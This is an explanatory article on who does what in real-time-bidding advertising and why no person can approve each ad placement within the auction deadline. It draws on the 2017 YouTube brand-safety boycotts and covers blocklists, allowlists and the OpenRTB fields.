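# Human roles in real-time-bidding advertising and the 2017 brand-safety boycotts

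## What is real-time bidding, and who takes part in it?

Real-time bidding (RTB) is a way of selling online advertising space by auction while the page or app that will show the ad is still loading. Each auction sells one impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. If a thousand people open a newspaper article with room for three ads, up to three thousand separate auctions take place, each with its own bidders and price. An auction usually has to finish in roughly 100 milliseconds, so software places the bids, following instructions that people gave it beforehand.

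RTB is one form of programmatic advertising, the buying and selling of ad space by software, with or without an auction. RTB accounted for 74 percent of programmatic spending, and $8.7 billion in the United States, according to *If you are not paying for it, you are the product* (2017), a study of what advertisers pay to reach individual web users. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that about nine in ten dollars of digital display advertising are now spent programmatically, though not all through RTB auctions.

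The trade drew wide public attention in 2017, when The Times of London found well-known organisations' ads running on extremist YouTube videos and hundreds of advertisers withdrew. Buyers had paid for space on videos they had never seen. Following one ad helps explain how that could happen.

### From budget to screen

In a 2015 post for ad buyers, Google gave the example of a sporting-goods retailer that sponsors cycling events and wants to reach people who are thinking of buying a bicycle. The retailer is the advertiser. Like many large advertisers, it might hand the work to a media agency, a firm that plans campaigns and buys ad space for clients. According to *Appendix M*, a 2020 paper on display advertising by the UK's competition regulator, the client tells the agency what the campaign is for and how it will judge success, then sets the budget, dates, audience and creative (the ad's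 image, text or video). Some clients add a blocklist of sites to avoid, or an allowlist of the only sites they will accept. The agency recommends platforms, methods and audiences, and charges either a fixed fee or a commission. Fees range from 2 to 25 percent of the money spent on ad space.

Staff at the agency's trading desk carry out the plan. They operate a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for impressions on an advertiser's behalf, and set the campaign's budget, bid limits, audiences and exclusions. WPP, the advertising group, told the regulator that clients often prefer this to letting the DSP company's own staff run a campaign, because that company also serves their competitors and might inadvertently reveal information. Other advertisers have taken the job in-house. American Express began buying some of its advertising directly through Google's DSP in 2018 to keep ownership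 of its performance data.

The publisher owns the page, app or video where an ad appears. A newspaper with a website, for example, uses a supply-side platform (SSP), software that offers a publisher's ad space for sale. The newspaper's staff can adjust the SSP's settings. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (Yuan, Wang and Zhao, 2013) described SSPs that let a publisher set a minimum price for one slot on the page, or even for one advertiser. The ad exchange is the marketplace between the DSP and the SSP, and it runs the auction. Exchanges and SSPs began as separate businesses, but the regulator found that by 2020 the same companies mostly did both jobs.

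Now a woman who has spent the week comparing bicycles opens a recipe on the newspaper's site. What follows is automatic:

1. The page alerts the newspaper's SSP that a slot is free, and the SSP passes the offer to the exchange.
2. The exchange sends a bid request, a message describing the impression, to many DSPs at once. It carries details of the page and of the reader, such as her location.
3. Each DSP compares the impression with the campaigns of all its customers, sometimes adding data from outside suppliers. The retailer's DSP matches the reader to the audience of likely bicycle buyers and returns a bid, together with the creative to show if the bid wins.
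4. The exchange ranks the bids by price, and by any priorities the newspaper has set, and passes on the winner.
5. The newspaper's ad server, the program that makes the final choice, compares the winning bid with any deals the newspaper has struck directly with advertisers. The bicycle ad appears beside the recipe.

Bidders quote prices per thousand impressions, so a bid of £4 commits the retailer to at most 0.4 pence for this reader. If the next-highest bid was £3, the retailer would have paid 0.3 pence under the second-price rule that most exchanges used until 2018 or 2019, and pays the full 0.4 pence under the first-price rule that has since replaced it. At 0.3 pence each, a £10,000 budget buys about 3.3 million impressions. Even under the second-price rule, winners sometimes paid their full bid. Yuan and colleagues found in the 2013 logs of a British exchange that this happened for about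 40 percent of impressions, which made up 55.4 percent of the total cost. Publishers could set a "soft floor", a threshold beneath which the winner paid its whole bid, and advertisers did not always know about it.

### Ordering space on a named publication

In the older way of buying ads, a person chose the publication. A buyer at the agency agreed an insertion order with the publisher, which set the number of impressions, the period, the part of the site and the price. Yuan and colleagues date these contracts on the web to 1994. The buyer couldn't control which readers saw the ad or how often, and relied on the publication's reputation and what it reported about its audience.

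The bicycle retailer might have ordered half a million impressions on one newspaper's sports pages, approving the placement by choosing the newspaper. Nobody read every article in advance, so an ad could still appear beside an awkward story. But somebody had picked the newspaper, knew roughly what it printed, and could phone someone there when something went wrong.

Publishers could not predict exactly how many visitors they would have, and they owed a penalty if they delivered fewer impressions than they had promised, so some space always went unsold. From about 1996, ad networks collected this unsold space from many sites and resold it. A publisher would offer a spare impression to each network in turn, starting with the one that had agreed to the highest price, until one accepted.

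Advertisers had already stopped choosing the publication for this part of their spending. They gave the network targeting rules, and the network matched ads to pages by keywords or to people by browsing history. Yuan and colleagues estimated that direct contracts accounted for more than 40 percent of impressions and networks for the rest. So even before RTB arrived, people no longer chose the publication for much of web advertising.

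### When the auctions began, and who wanted them

Histories of real-time bidding differ by a few years on when it began. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) dates the start to around 2005, with exchanges such as Right Media. But ClickZ's *Google's Ad Exchange Opens for Business*, a news report from September 2009, described Right Media as the dominant exchange and noted that it did not yet offer bidding in real time, though some smaller marketplaces did. The exchanges came first, and auctions of single impressions became common on them later.

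Yuan and colleagues date the start of real-time bidding (RTB) to 2009, as does *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025). On 17 September of that year, Google introduced the marketplace that the trade calls AdX in a post titled *Announcing the new DoubleClick Ad Exchange* (2009). Google (2011) reported that RTB rose from 8 percent of spending on AdX in January 2010 to 68 percent in May 2011.

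Both sellers and buyers wanted the change. To the bicycle retailer, a reader who is comparing bicycles is worth many times the average reader of the same page, but a flat price for a block of impressions doesn't reflect the difference. With an auction for each impression, the newspaper could sell to the highest bidder and reach buyers its own sales staff would never have met. Advertisers could use what they knew about their customers, bid only on the impressions they wanted, limit how often one person saw the same ad, and work through a single DSP instead of keeping accounts with several networks.

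Buyers also expected more control. Matt Spiegel, who ran the agency business OMG Digital, told ClickZ that the attraction was "more transparency and visibility on the buy side". In 2009, Google promised that buyers using AdX would "control where their ads appear and don't appear".

### Choosing a reader, with the page attached

Buyers mostly used the new control to choose people. Yuan and colleagues considered this an improvement and described it as a move from "inventory-centric" to "user-centric" buying, where inventory means ad space. In 2015 Google let users of its DSP pick audiences by age and gender, by more than 80 types of lifestyle and interest, by signs that a person was about to buy something, and by resemblance to existing customers. These settings describe a person, and the ad appears on whatever page that person happens to open. In the example the page was a recipe, but it could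 as easily have been a conspiracy forum.

One publisher complained to the UK regulator that buyers in open auctions typically value the user more than the site, so ad space on a carefully edited site sells for much the same price as space on a site with less attentive readers. Publishers of expensive journalism have an obvious interest in making this complaint, but Yuan and colleagues, who had no such stake, also saw buyers shifting their focus from the site to the user.

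Buyers could still insist on particular publications through a private marketplace or a programmatic guaranteed deal. A private marketplace is an auction open only to invited bidders, and a programmatic guaranteed deal is close to the old insertion order, but with software handling the paperwork. Both offer less reach than an open auction, where anyone may bid and buyers have access to hundreds of thousands of publishers. But the regulator found that advertisers had less control over where their ads ran in open auctions. One intermediary explained that the buyer has to rely on the seller's declaration and cannot check it.

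Some declarations were false. Google reported in 2015 that it had caught a site for pirated films offering its ad space under the name of a well-known newspaper. It also reported that 10 percent of the ad space offered as belonging to two popular American newspapers belonged to someone else.

Brand safety is the practice of keeping ads away from content that could harm the advertiser's reputation. An ad can reach the person the advertiser wanted, at a good price, and still be unsafe for the brand because of the page or video it appears with.

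### Open exchanges and YouTube

The retailer's ad reaches the recipe page through an open exchange, where many unrelated publishers sell ad space and software from many companies can bid. YouTube is a different market, though accounts of the 2017 boycotts often do not distinguish it from the exchanges. In a 2020 note to the OECD, the UK authorities divided display advertising in the same way, between large platforms that sell their own space through their own buying tools and other publishers that sell through a chain of intermediaries. On YouTube, Google owns the platform, runs the auction and supplies the software advertisers use to bid. The video's owner is the publisher and receives a share of the revenue.

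Google also used to sell some YouTube space through AdX, where independent DSPs could bid for it. In August 2015 it announced that this would stop at the end of the year (Google, 2015). Neal Mohan, the vice-president who wrote the post, called the volume small and said the company wanted to concentrate on the formats and channels most of its partners used. He chiefly meant TrueView, the skippable format that made up 85 percent of ads within YouTube videos, which buyers could already get through Google's own DSP, DoubleClick Bid Manager. AdExchanger's *Google To Yank YouTube Inventory Out Of AdX By Year's End* gave a reported figure of 5 percent for the share of YouTube buying that went through the exchange.

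Flood (2015) pointed out in *Google to Prevent Non-Google DSPs from Buying YouTube Inventory* that other companies' DSPs would have no programmatic access to YouTube after the change. Advertisers could buy through Bid Manager, through AdWords (Google's self-service tool, better known for search ads) or from Google's sales staff. Favoured resellers might also get special access, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Insiders Fear Google Tilts The Advantage Further In Its Favor*. Brett Wilson, chief executive of the independent DSP TubeMogul, protested that advertisers could no longer use data for targeting on YouTube, but said YouTube had taken less than 5 percent of the spending through his software. The UK government's *Appendix ZA Separation remedies* shows that the restriction was still in place in 2020, when the UK regulator was considering whether to make Google open YouTube's ad space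 to outside DSPs.

An ad on a YouTube video in March 2017 would not ordinarily have come through AdX. Ponsford's *Government and Guardian suspend Youtube ads after Times revelations over extremist material* describes how The Times found the Guardian's membership offer on a video for the far-right group Britain First. But Fortune (2017) wrote that the problem appeared to involve AdX, and MarTech's *Havas, the Guardian, British govt. blacklist Google, YouTube for 'unacceptable' ad placements* carried the Guardian's statement that it had bought the ads through AdX.

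The buying tools probably explain the mix-up. AdWords reached YouTube and the websites on AdX, and Bid Manager reached YouTube as well as about 70 exchanges and other partners. A buyer could use one tool for both YouTube and an exchange, and might well call the whole purchase by the exchange's name.

An advertiser had different people to question about a bad placement in each market. On an open exchange, it was buying space on a stranger's page, described in a message that had passed through several companies. On YouTube, Google hosted the video and controlled the uploader's account and the buying tool, so the advertiser depended on checks that Google had made, or would let others make, to know what its ad would run beside.

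## Why can no person approve a placement during the auction?

To approve the recipe page for the bicycle ad, a person would have to see the page, judge it and answer before the exchange stopped taking bids, usually in less than a second. The retailer would need millions of these judgments a month, and each would cost more than the ad space itself. Buying the space earlier would remove the deadline but would not reduce the number of impressions or the cost of reviewing each one.

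### One auction against the clock

The exchange sets the deadline in a field of the bid request called tmax. *OpenRTB Version 3.0* (IAB Tech Lab, 2020), a version of the industry's standard for these messages, defines tmax as the longest time in milliseconds that the exchange allows for bids to arrive, including their travel over the internet. If tmax is 100, the exchange must receive the answer from the retailer's DSP within a tenth of a second of sending the request.

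Suppose the exchange sets tmax to 100 milliseconds for the recipe page. The timeline below shows one plausible sequence. The ten milliseconds of computing come from *The Second-Price Knapsack Problem* (2018), a paper on bidding strategy, and the other intervals are illustrative.

| Clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The page opens and calls the newspaper's SSP, which passes the offer to the exchange |
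| 10 ms | The exchange sends out bid requests with tmax set to 100 |
| 30 ms | The request reaches the DSP's servers |
| 40 ms | The DSP has chosen a price and a creative, and sends its response |
| 60 ms | The response reaches the exchange |
| 110 ms | Bidding closes; the exchange ignores later answers and ranks the rest |
| 120 ms | The newspaper's ad server compares the winner with its direct deals and picks the bicycle ad |
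| After 120 ms | The reader's browser fetches the image and draws it |

In its ten milliseconds the DSP has to read the request, apply the campaign's targeting rules, check how often this reader has already seen the ad, estimate what the impression is worth and pick a creative. Network travel takes up most of the remaining time. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre in a millisecond, so a message between Amsterdam and northern Virginia needs at least 31 milliseconds each way. A DSP with servers only in Virginia would need at least 62 milliseconds of travel time to answer a request from Amsterdam. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* therefore advises bidders to put their servers near its four trading locations in Virginia, the San Francisco Bay Area, Amsterdam and Singapore. According to PPC Land, opening a new connection requires another round trip, so the first request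 on a connection is the most likely to time out.

Each extra company in the chain uses some of the time. IAB Tech Lab tells exchanges to lower tmax before passing a request along, to allow for their own processing and the additional hop.

A DSP that held every bid for a human reviewer would miss every deadline and soon receive few bid requests. Google excludes late bids from the auction, however high they are, and the impression goes to a bidder that answered in time. Google also requires 85 percent of a bidder's responses to arrive within the deadline, and sends fewer requests to bidders that fall short. Its limit is tighter during testing, when a bidder qualifies for impressions at a location only if at most 2 percent of requests there miss the deadline.

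### The figure of 100 milliseconds

Writers about the trade often say that an auction lasts 100 milliseconds. Google (2014) used this figure when inviting marketers to run their bidding on its cloud service, and *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) gives it as an example of how long bidders have to reply. Google still tells buyers in a brochure that the whole exchange happens "within around 100 milliseconds".

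Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bid, depending on the ad's format and the type of auction, according to *Real-time Bidding*, its documentation for engineers who build bidders. Each bid request gives its exact limit in the tmax field. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, wrote in October 2025 that most auctions must finish within 200 to 300 milliseconds. So some auctions do have a deadline of 100 milliseconds, but that is close to the short end of Google's range.

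Getting an ad onto a page can take much longer than one bidder's deadline. Many publishers use header bidding, in which code on the page asks several exchanges or bidders for prices at once, and the publisher's ad server then chooses among the answers. *No More Chasing Waterfalls* (2019) found that header bidding had a median delay of about 600 milliseconds. The delay was more than a second on about 35 percent of the websites and more than five seconds on as many as 4 percent. In AdExchanger's *The IAB Tech Lab Releases Its First Framework For Agentic Ad Buying*, Anthony Katsur, IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, gave 400 to 600 milliseconds as the typical time to serve an ad.

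None of these times is long enough for a person to review a page. Five seconds is very little time to judge one, enough for the headline, the main picture and perhaps the first paragraph, yet it is five times Google's longest deadline. A reviewer might just have had time on the slowest few websites in the 2019 study, but only because something had gone wrong there.

Publishers could agree to wait, but people dislike slow pages. The 2019 study cites an average page-load time of 8.66 seconds, against an industry recommendation of three. PPC Land reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, found in early 2026 that sales conversions were about 3.5 percent lower for every additional 100 milliseconds its shops took to load their main content. That result may not apply to news sites, and an ad can load after the article around it. But if the ad arrives five seconds late, the reader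 may already have scrolled past the space.

### Twenty million opportunities a second

In The Trade Desk's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), chief executive Jeff Green said the company, a large DSP, looks at 20 million ad opportunities every second. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) described DSPs valuing close to a million requests a second. If a person spent five seconds on each of The Trade Desk's opportunities, 100 million people would have to be reviewing at any given moment, day and night.

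Human reviewers would not need to check every placement offered to a demand-side platform (DSP), because the platform declines to bid on most of them. According to AWS's *Next-generation programmatic advertising*, more than 90 percent of DSP responses are refusals to bid.

A single campaign makes a fairer test. Take one that wins 10 million impressions in a month, and give a reviewer five seconds for each:

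10,000,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000,000 seconds ≈ 13,900 hours

At 160 working hours a month, one advertiser's campaign would need about 87 full-time reviewers. Each would make 5,760 decisions in an eight-hour day without a break. The bicycle retailer's 3.3 million impressions would take 29 people a month to review.

Even 87 reviewers would be too few if they had to approve placements before the bid. A DSP doesn't know when it bids whether it will win, so they would have to approve the losing bids too. If the campaign won one auction in five, it would need about 434 reviewers to check 50 million pages.

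### The price of five seconds

At $15 an hour, five seconds of a reviewer's time costs about 2.1 cents, while an impression bought at $10 per thousand costs 1 cent. The campaign would spend $100,000 on ad space and about $208,000 on reviewers' wages alone. Many impressions, including the retailer's, cost less than a cent, so reviewing them would be even more expensive relative to the ad space.

A reviewer would have to decide in about a quarter of a second for review to add no more than 10% to the price of a one-cent impression.

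Software companies in this market already try to save amounts far smaller than a reviewer's wage. AWS gives the example of a DSP that receives 100,000 bid requests a second, or 259.2 billion a month, and pays $13,666 a month for networking. That is about five cents per million requests, so one five-second human review would cost as much as networking for roughly 400,000 requests. AWS has an interest in making this bill look high, because it is selling a service that it says would cut it to $2,192. But PPC Land's *Bedrock becomes first DSP to run its bidder inside an exchange* (2026) also explains that DSPs evaluate only a fraction of the available impressions because processing each request costs money. Human approval of each placement would be far too expensive.

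### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what anyone can gain by speeding up part of a job. The usual formula for it is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. However large s grows, the speedup never passes 1/(1 − p), because the rest of the job still takes as long as it did.

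If a human reviewer had to approve each placement during the auction, the machines would take 0.1 seconds and the reviewer 5, for a total of 5.1 seconds. The machines' share of that time, p, would be 0.1/5.1, or about 0.02. Infinitely fast machines would reduce the total to 5 seconds, a gain of 2 percent, while removing the reviewer would reduce it to 0.1 seconds, which is 51 times faster. Eighty-seven reviewers could get through more impressions than one, but each impression would still wait five seconds.

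In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern uses the same law to argue that competition pushes people out of automated decisions generally. In high-frequency trading, for example, software buys and sells shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of trading, and the firm will lose to one without an overseer. Gwern adds that this makes the losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012, unsurprising, because competition left firms with few people in the process who could step in.

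Gwern also doubts that the remaining overseers do much good, because people who check a machine's output all day lose the skill to correct it and start to approve whatever it proposes. That worry seems fair for someone making 5,760 decisions a day, nearly all about harmless pages.

Amdahl's formula accounts only for the time a reviewer adds, though, and not for the harm the reviewer might prevent. An advertiser that expected one bad placement to cost it millions might accept a slower process, and Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop automation. But an advertiser in an open auction doesn't have that choice, because the exchange won't delay the auction for a review.

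### Bidders inside the exchange

Engineers are meanwhile trying to shorten the time the machines take. In 2025 AWS announced a private network that carries bidding traffic with delays of a few milliseconds. On 21 April 2026 Bedrock Platform, a London DSP, removed most of the distance bidding traffic has to travel by starting to run its bidder inside the data centres of Index Exchange, an SSP that also runs auctions. Bedrock packages its software as a container, a sealed bundle of code that runs in isolation on another company's machines. Index Exchange reports that the container does its work in under five milliseconds. In *Bedrock Debuts Containerized DSP Deployment on Index Cloud*, the company says that Bedrock keeps full control of its bidding decisions.

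IAB Tech Lab finalized the first version of its standard for such arrangements, the Agentic Real Time Framework, on 12 August 2026. The exchange sends part of the bid request to a partner's container, which proposes changes such as attaching the reader to an audience or adjusting a minimum price. The exchange then decides which changes to accept. Katsur told MediaPost, in *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying*, that the framework could cut round trips of about 600 to 800 milliseconds by as much as 80 percent, which would leave 120 to 160. Elsewhere IAB Tech Lab has put the saving at 90 percent, a figure that PPC Land notes nobody independent has checked.

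Nobody proposes giving the saved time to human reviewers. Damian Naglak, Bedrock's head of engineering, wants to use it to evaluate every impression on a deal, "not a sampled slice", and PPC Land expects bidders to run heavier models in the same window. Some of the time could go to checking. Katsur told AdExchanger that fraud detection, which often happens only at the point of payment, could move ahead of the bid. Faster machines would make a human reviewer's delay larger by comparison. If the machines' share fell from 100 milliseconds to 10, removing the reviewer would make the process 501 times faster, up from 51.

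Sealed containers may also make it harder to find out afterwards why an ad ran where it did. PPC Land reports criticism that decisions now happen inside software that neither buyer nor seller can inspect, and that the exchange does not have to tell partners which of their proposals it rejected.

### If the deadline went away

The deadline exists because the publisher sells the space while the reader waits for the page to load. Buyers and sellers can still agree on terms beforehand, and OpenRTB has a field for these deals, including fixed-price ones. Software must answer each bid request within the deadline, tmax, but it carries out a decision that people made days or weeks earlier.

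The standard also allows a gap between the auction and the display, as in IAB Tech Lab's example of a digital billboard. One field gives the time when the ad is due to appear, and another gives the number of seconds that may pass first. An exchange could sell an evening billboard slot in the morning, and a person could check the location in between if the two sides had agreed on a right to refuse. One showing on a billboard can also count as many impressions because many people walk past it. At 14.2 impressions per showing, a figure mentioned in the standard, a five-second review costs about 0.15 cents per impression instead of 2.1.

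An ordinary web campaign doesn't have that advantage. Even if every publisher held every slot open for an hour, having a person approve each impression separately would still take 13,900 hours for the campaign with 10 million impressions, and would still cost twice as much as the ad space.

Those two problems shrink when one approval covers many impressions. Suppose the 10 million impressions fall on 200,000 different pages, spread over 5,000 sites, and allow a reviewer more time for each larger decision, again at $15 an hour:

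| What the reviewer approves | Number | Time for each | Total hours | Cost per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every impression | 10,000,000 | 5 seconds | 13,900 | 2.1 cents |
| Every page, once | 200,000 | 30 seconds | 1,670 | 0.25 cents |
| Every site, once | 5,000 | 5 minutes | 417 | 0.06 cents |

Two or three people could vet the sites in a month, for about 6 percent of what the ad space costs. The page and site counts are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Vetting twice as many sites would still add only about an eighth of a cent to the cost of each impression.

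Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a similar point with a model of people working with AI agents, in which decisions that need human judgment are the part of the work that can't be sped up in Amdahl's law. The model assumes that checking takes effort in proportion to the output, so better machines make people faster, but twice the work still needs about twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions could fail, including the assumption that decisions are independent. Where one high-level decision settles many later ones, people have much less to specify, though Liang expects their effort to keep growing almost in step with the work. Even with that growth, an advertiser can manage an allowlist, because people approve 5,000 sites instead of 10 million impressions.

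Arranging ad purchases in advance has drawbacks. Green told The Trade Desk's investors that, historically, roughly 90 percent of the deals set up on its system never reached a useful size, because people had configured them badly, could not work out what was wrong, or found that they performed poorly. The Trade Desk prefers open bidding, but its customers' failed deals are still reasonable evidence that buying in advance takes skill and attention. Green also said that buyers of streaming television ads were moving from insertion orders and programmatic guaranteed deals towards bidding.

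A reviewer who approves a site also approves pages it will publish later. That may be a reasonable bet for a newspaper, since the same editors will choose its future stories, but it is a poor one for a video platform, where strangers upload the material. Approving YouTube as a site would cover every channel on it, so a careful buyer would have to approve individual channels or videos and keep reviewing new ones as uploaders added them.

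## What do people decide before the auction?

An advertiser that approves a site or channel once settles thousands of placements in advance. People make three other decisions of this kind when they set up the campaign, approve the creative, and admit the publisher to the market. The table shows who usually does this work for an advertiser that employs an agency, like the bicycle retailer. Advertisers without an agency do the agency's part themselves.

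| What people approve | Advertiser | Agency | Platform or exchange | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Sets the goal and the total budget | Chooses bid limits, audience and frequency, and enters them in the DSP | Bids within the settings | Sets minimum prices |
| Creative | Signs off the ad | Makes it or uploads it | Reviews the ad and the page it links to | Refuses certain advertisers and products |
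| Publisher | Can insist on named publications | Picks exchanges and deals | Admits the publisher and checks it again later | Applies, and accepts the content rules |
| Sites, channels and words | Decides what the brand must avoid | Compiles the list and updates it | Checks each impression against the list | Keeps its own list of unwanted advertisers |

### The campaign

The campaign settings are standing instructions to the DSP. The retailer's settings might specify a budget of £10,000 for September, a maximum of £4 per thousand impressions, an audience of likely bicycle buyers in Britain, and a limit of three ads per person per day. The agency's trader starts the campaign and adjusts it as the reports come in.

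The settings don't have to mention any page. Meta's *Placement Targeting*, a guide for developers whose software buys ads on Facebook and Instagram, includes a sample request of about ten lines of code that sets a bid, a daily budget, an audience (people in the United States) and a strict content filter.

The settings also affect one another. A budget of £10,000 over 30 days is £333 a day, which buys about 111,000 impressions at £3 per thousand. With a limit of three per person, the DSP needs to reach at least 37,000 different people a day to spend the money. If it can't find that many on acceptable pages, part of the budget goes unspent unless the trader raises the limit, widens the audience, pays more, or accepts more sites. The trader therefore sees the drawback of a strict site list in reports within days, but may never see the benefit of avoiding a bad page.

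### Retargeting

Retargeting means showing ads to people on other sites after they have visited the advertiser's site. The retailer adds a few lines of the DSP's code to its product pages. When a woman looks at a touring bike, the code stores an identifier in her browser, traditionally in a cookie (a small file that the DSP can read later). The DSP adds the identifier to a list of people who looked at touring bikes and didn't buy one. That evening she opens the recipe page, and the bid request includes an identifier that the DSP can match to its list. The DSP bids, often more than it would for a stranger, and she sees an ad for the same bike beside the recipe.

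The trader approves retargeting by choosing a list of visitors and a period, such as everyone who came to the retailer's site in the past 30 days. A visitor on the list might open pages on forty sites in that time, and nobody at the retailer picked any of them. If one is a forum for a violent movement, she is still on the list and still as likely to buy a bicycle. Unless an exclusion covers the forum, the DSP can bid to show her the retailer's ad there.

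### The creative

People have time to judge the ad itself before the auction, because the retailer may run the same five versions for a month. The retailer's staff approve the ads first, and then the platform checks them. Meta usually finishes its review within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls* (2026), and 24 hours is more than 800,000 times as long as a 100-millisecond auction. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), the bidding standard, treats creative review as separate from the real-time exchange of messages.

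Software still does most of the ad review. Meta relies mainly on automated tools, starts before the ad runs and may review it again afterwards. At Google, people and software share the job, and reviewers look at everything from the ad to the page it links to. Davis (2018) reported in *Protecting our Ad Network* that Google removed over 3.2 billion ads in 2017, up from 700 million in 2015. Spending five seconds on each removed ad would have occupied about 2,300 people full time for the year, a large staff but one that a company of Google's size could hire, and that estimate leaves out the ads that passed.

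A reviewer who approves the bicycle ad has checked it for problems such as malware and deceptive buttons. The reviewer isn't responsible for where the ad will appear, so this step doesn't protect the advertiser from bad pages.

### The publisher

Google must accept a website as a publisher before the site can carry ads from its network. Davis wrote that the company looks at the site's traffic patterns and at whether its content is suitable for making money from ads. Odd traffic can be a sign of faked visits. The rules at the time barred ads on content that promoted discrimination against marginalised groups. Google added 20 publisher policies in 2017.

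Admission is the broadest of the four approvals because it covers every page the publisher adds later. A recipe blog accepted by Google with twelve pages might have 2,000 pages a year later. Davis acknowledged that a publisher that complies today may not comply tomorrow, and said Google's teams therefore keep reviewing, with help from automated filters and user complaints. YouTube tightened its own rules for admitting channels after the 2017 boycotts.

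On an open exchange, the SSP or exchange decides which publishers to admit. The retailer takes no part in that decision, and its agency can only avoid the exchange, buy through a deal with chosen publishers, or use a list.

### An unknown page meets two kinds of list

A blocklist names the sites, channels or words to avoid, and the DSP may bid on everything else. An allowlist names the approved sites or channels, and the DSP bids on nothing else. If people compile them well, the two lists have much the same effect on familiar sites, but only a blocklist lets the DSP bid on a site that nobody has considered.

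Suppose a small website that the exchange admitted last week publishes a page at nine in the morning. Nobody at the retailer or the agency has heard of the site. At five past nine the woman opens the page, and the retailer's DSP receives a bid request with the site's address.

In the first version of the campaign, the agency has given the DSP a blocklist of 10,000 sites. The DSP checks the list, finds that the site isn't on it, and calculates a bid. If the bid wins, the bicycle ad appears on the page while the site's owner is still proofreading the text.

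In the second version, everything is the same except that the agency has supplied an allowlist of 5,000 sites, about as many as JPMorgan Chase kept on its list in 2017. The site isn't on the list, so the DSP doesn't bid.

In both versions the DSP decided without knowing anything about the article. The result would be the same for a cyclist's diary and for terrorist propaganda:

| Page created this morning | Campaign with the blocklist | Campaign with the allowlist |
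|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's diary on an unknown site | Bids | Refuses |
| Extremist propaganda on an unknown site | Bids | Refuses |
| Extremist propaganda on a site the agency has already blocked | Refuses | Refuses |
| Report of a fatal crash in an approved newspaper | Bids | Bids |

A blocklist lets ads run on an unsuitable site until somebody notices them and adds the site to the list. If the agency spots the site in Friday's report and adds it, the DSP stops bidding there on Friday, but the ads from Monday to Thursday have already run. An allowlist can leave out suitable sites, such as the bicycle diary. This embarrasses nobody, but until somebody finds the diary and adds it, its owner earns nothing from the retailer, and the retailer misses readers who like bicycles.

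The allowlist doesn't help on the last line, because the agency approved the newspaper, not the article. How well an allowlist protects an advertiser depends on how narrow its entries are.

The agency can use a word list to block pages by their content. Blocking "crash" would keep the ad off the newspaper's report, but also off a review of crash helmets. A pre-bid filter can also block individual pages by checking a page's stored classification before the DSP bids, but a page that is five minutes old may not have one yet.

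Advertisers on large platforms use similar lists. Meta offers block lists of publishers and "Content Allow Lists", which let an advertiser and an approved outside company review and customise a list of Facebook videos suitable for carrying the advertiser's ads. These allowlists take more work to maintain than a list of newspapers because somebody has to watch the videos.

### How the bidding standard began

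OpenRTB, the standard for messages between exchanges and bidders, started as a way of exchanging blocklists. Three DSPs (DataXu, MediaMath and Turn) and three SSPs (Admeld, PubMatic and the Rubicon Project) launched it as a pilot in November 2010. Their press release, *Industry Leaders Team to Drive New Open RTB Standards* (2010), called managing the blocklists of publishers and advertisers one of the industry's "most error-prone" and labour-intensive jobs. The companies released version 1.0, a format for blocklists, that December. A format for bids followed in February 2011, first for mobile ads, and version 2.0 combined mobile, display and video that June.

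Bill Simmons, DataXu's chief technology officer, explained the first version with two examples in AdExchanger's *In The Name Of Efficiency, Buy- And Sell-Side Companies Create OpenRTB Standard*. The Wall Street Journal might refuse ads for alcohol, tobacco and rival news organisations. It might also refuse Toyota's ads, because its own sales staff already sold space to Toyota directly and would not want the carmaker buying the same space for less at auction. McDonald's might want to avoid vegetarian sites and articles about child obesity. The SSP would publish the newspaper's restrictions, and every DSP would download them in advance and leave out bids that broke them.

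Today each bid request can include the publisher's restrictions. The field badv lists the web addresses of blocked advertisers, such as ford.com, and bcat lists blocked categories of advertiser from a standard list. If the newspaper has sold its cycling pages to a rival bicycle shop, its staff can add the retailer's address to badv, and the retailer's DSP should then not bid on the retailer's behalf. If they don't want gambling ads, they can add that category to bcat. They make each choice once in the SSP's settings, and the SSP copies it into millions of requests.

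An exchange can also limit which buyers may bid. The standard calls the advertiser or agency that a DSP bids for a "seat", and the exchange can send a list of either permitted seats (wseat) or blocked ones (bseat), but should not send both. If it sends neither, any buyer may bid. Newer versions give publishers the same choice for categories of advertiser, with acat for allowed categories and bcat for blocked ones. But Equativ's *Open RTB API integration*, a guide for companies that offer ad space through its exchange, marks acat as unsupported, so these companies can send Equativ only the categories they refuse.

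These fields protect the publisher from unwanted ads. The request has no equivalent field for the retailer's list of unwanted sites, which the DSP keeps and checks itself. The check works only if the seller gives the site's true address.

### Campaigns that choose their own placements

Software has been taking over the settings too, starting with the price. In automated bidding, the trader sets a target and the DSP or platform works out each bid. If the retailer will pay £20 for a sale, and the software estimates that a reader has a 1 in 5,000 chance of buying, the impression is worth £20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4 pence, which makes the bid £4 per thousand impressions. For a reader with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the bid rises to £20 per thousand. A person has approved the £20 target but may never see either bid.

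Meta offers four versions of this, according to PPC Land. It recommends buying results at the lowest cost with no cap, but an advertiser can cap the cost of a result, cap the bid, or set a minimum return on its spending. Meta's system can also divide one budget among a campaign's ad sets, which are groups of ads that share settings. According to Meta's *Advantage Campaign Budget*, people can still set different bids or minimum returns for each ad set unless they leave bidding fully automatic.

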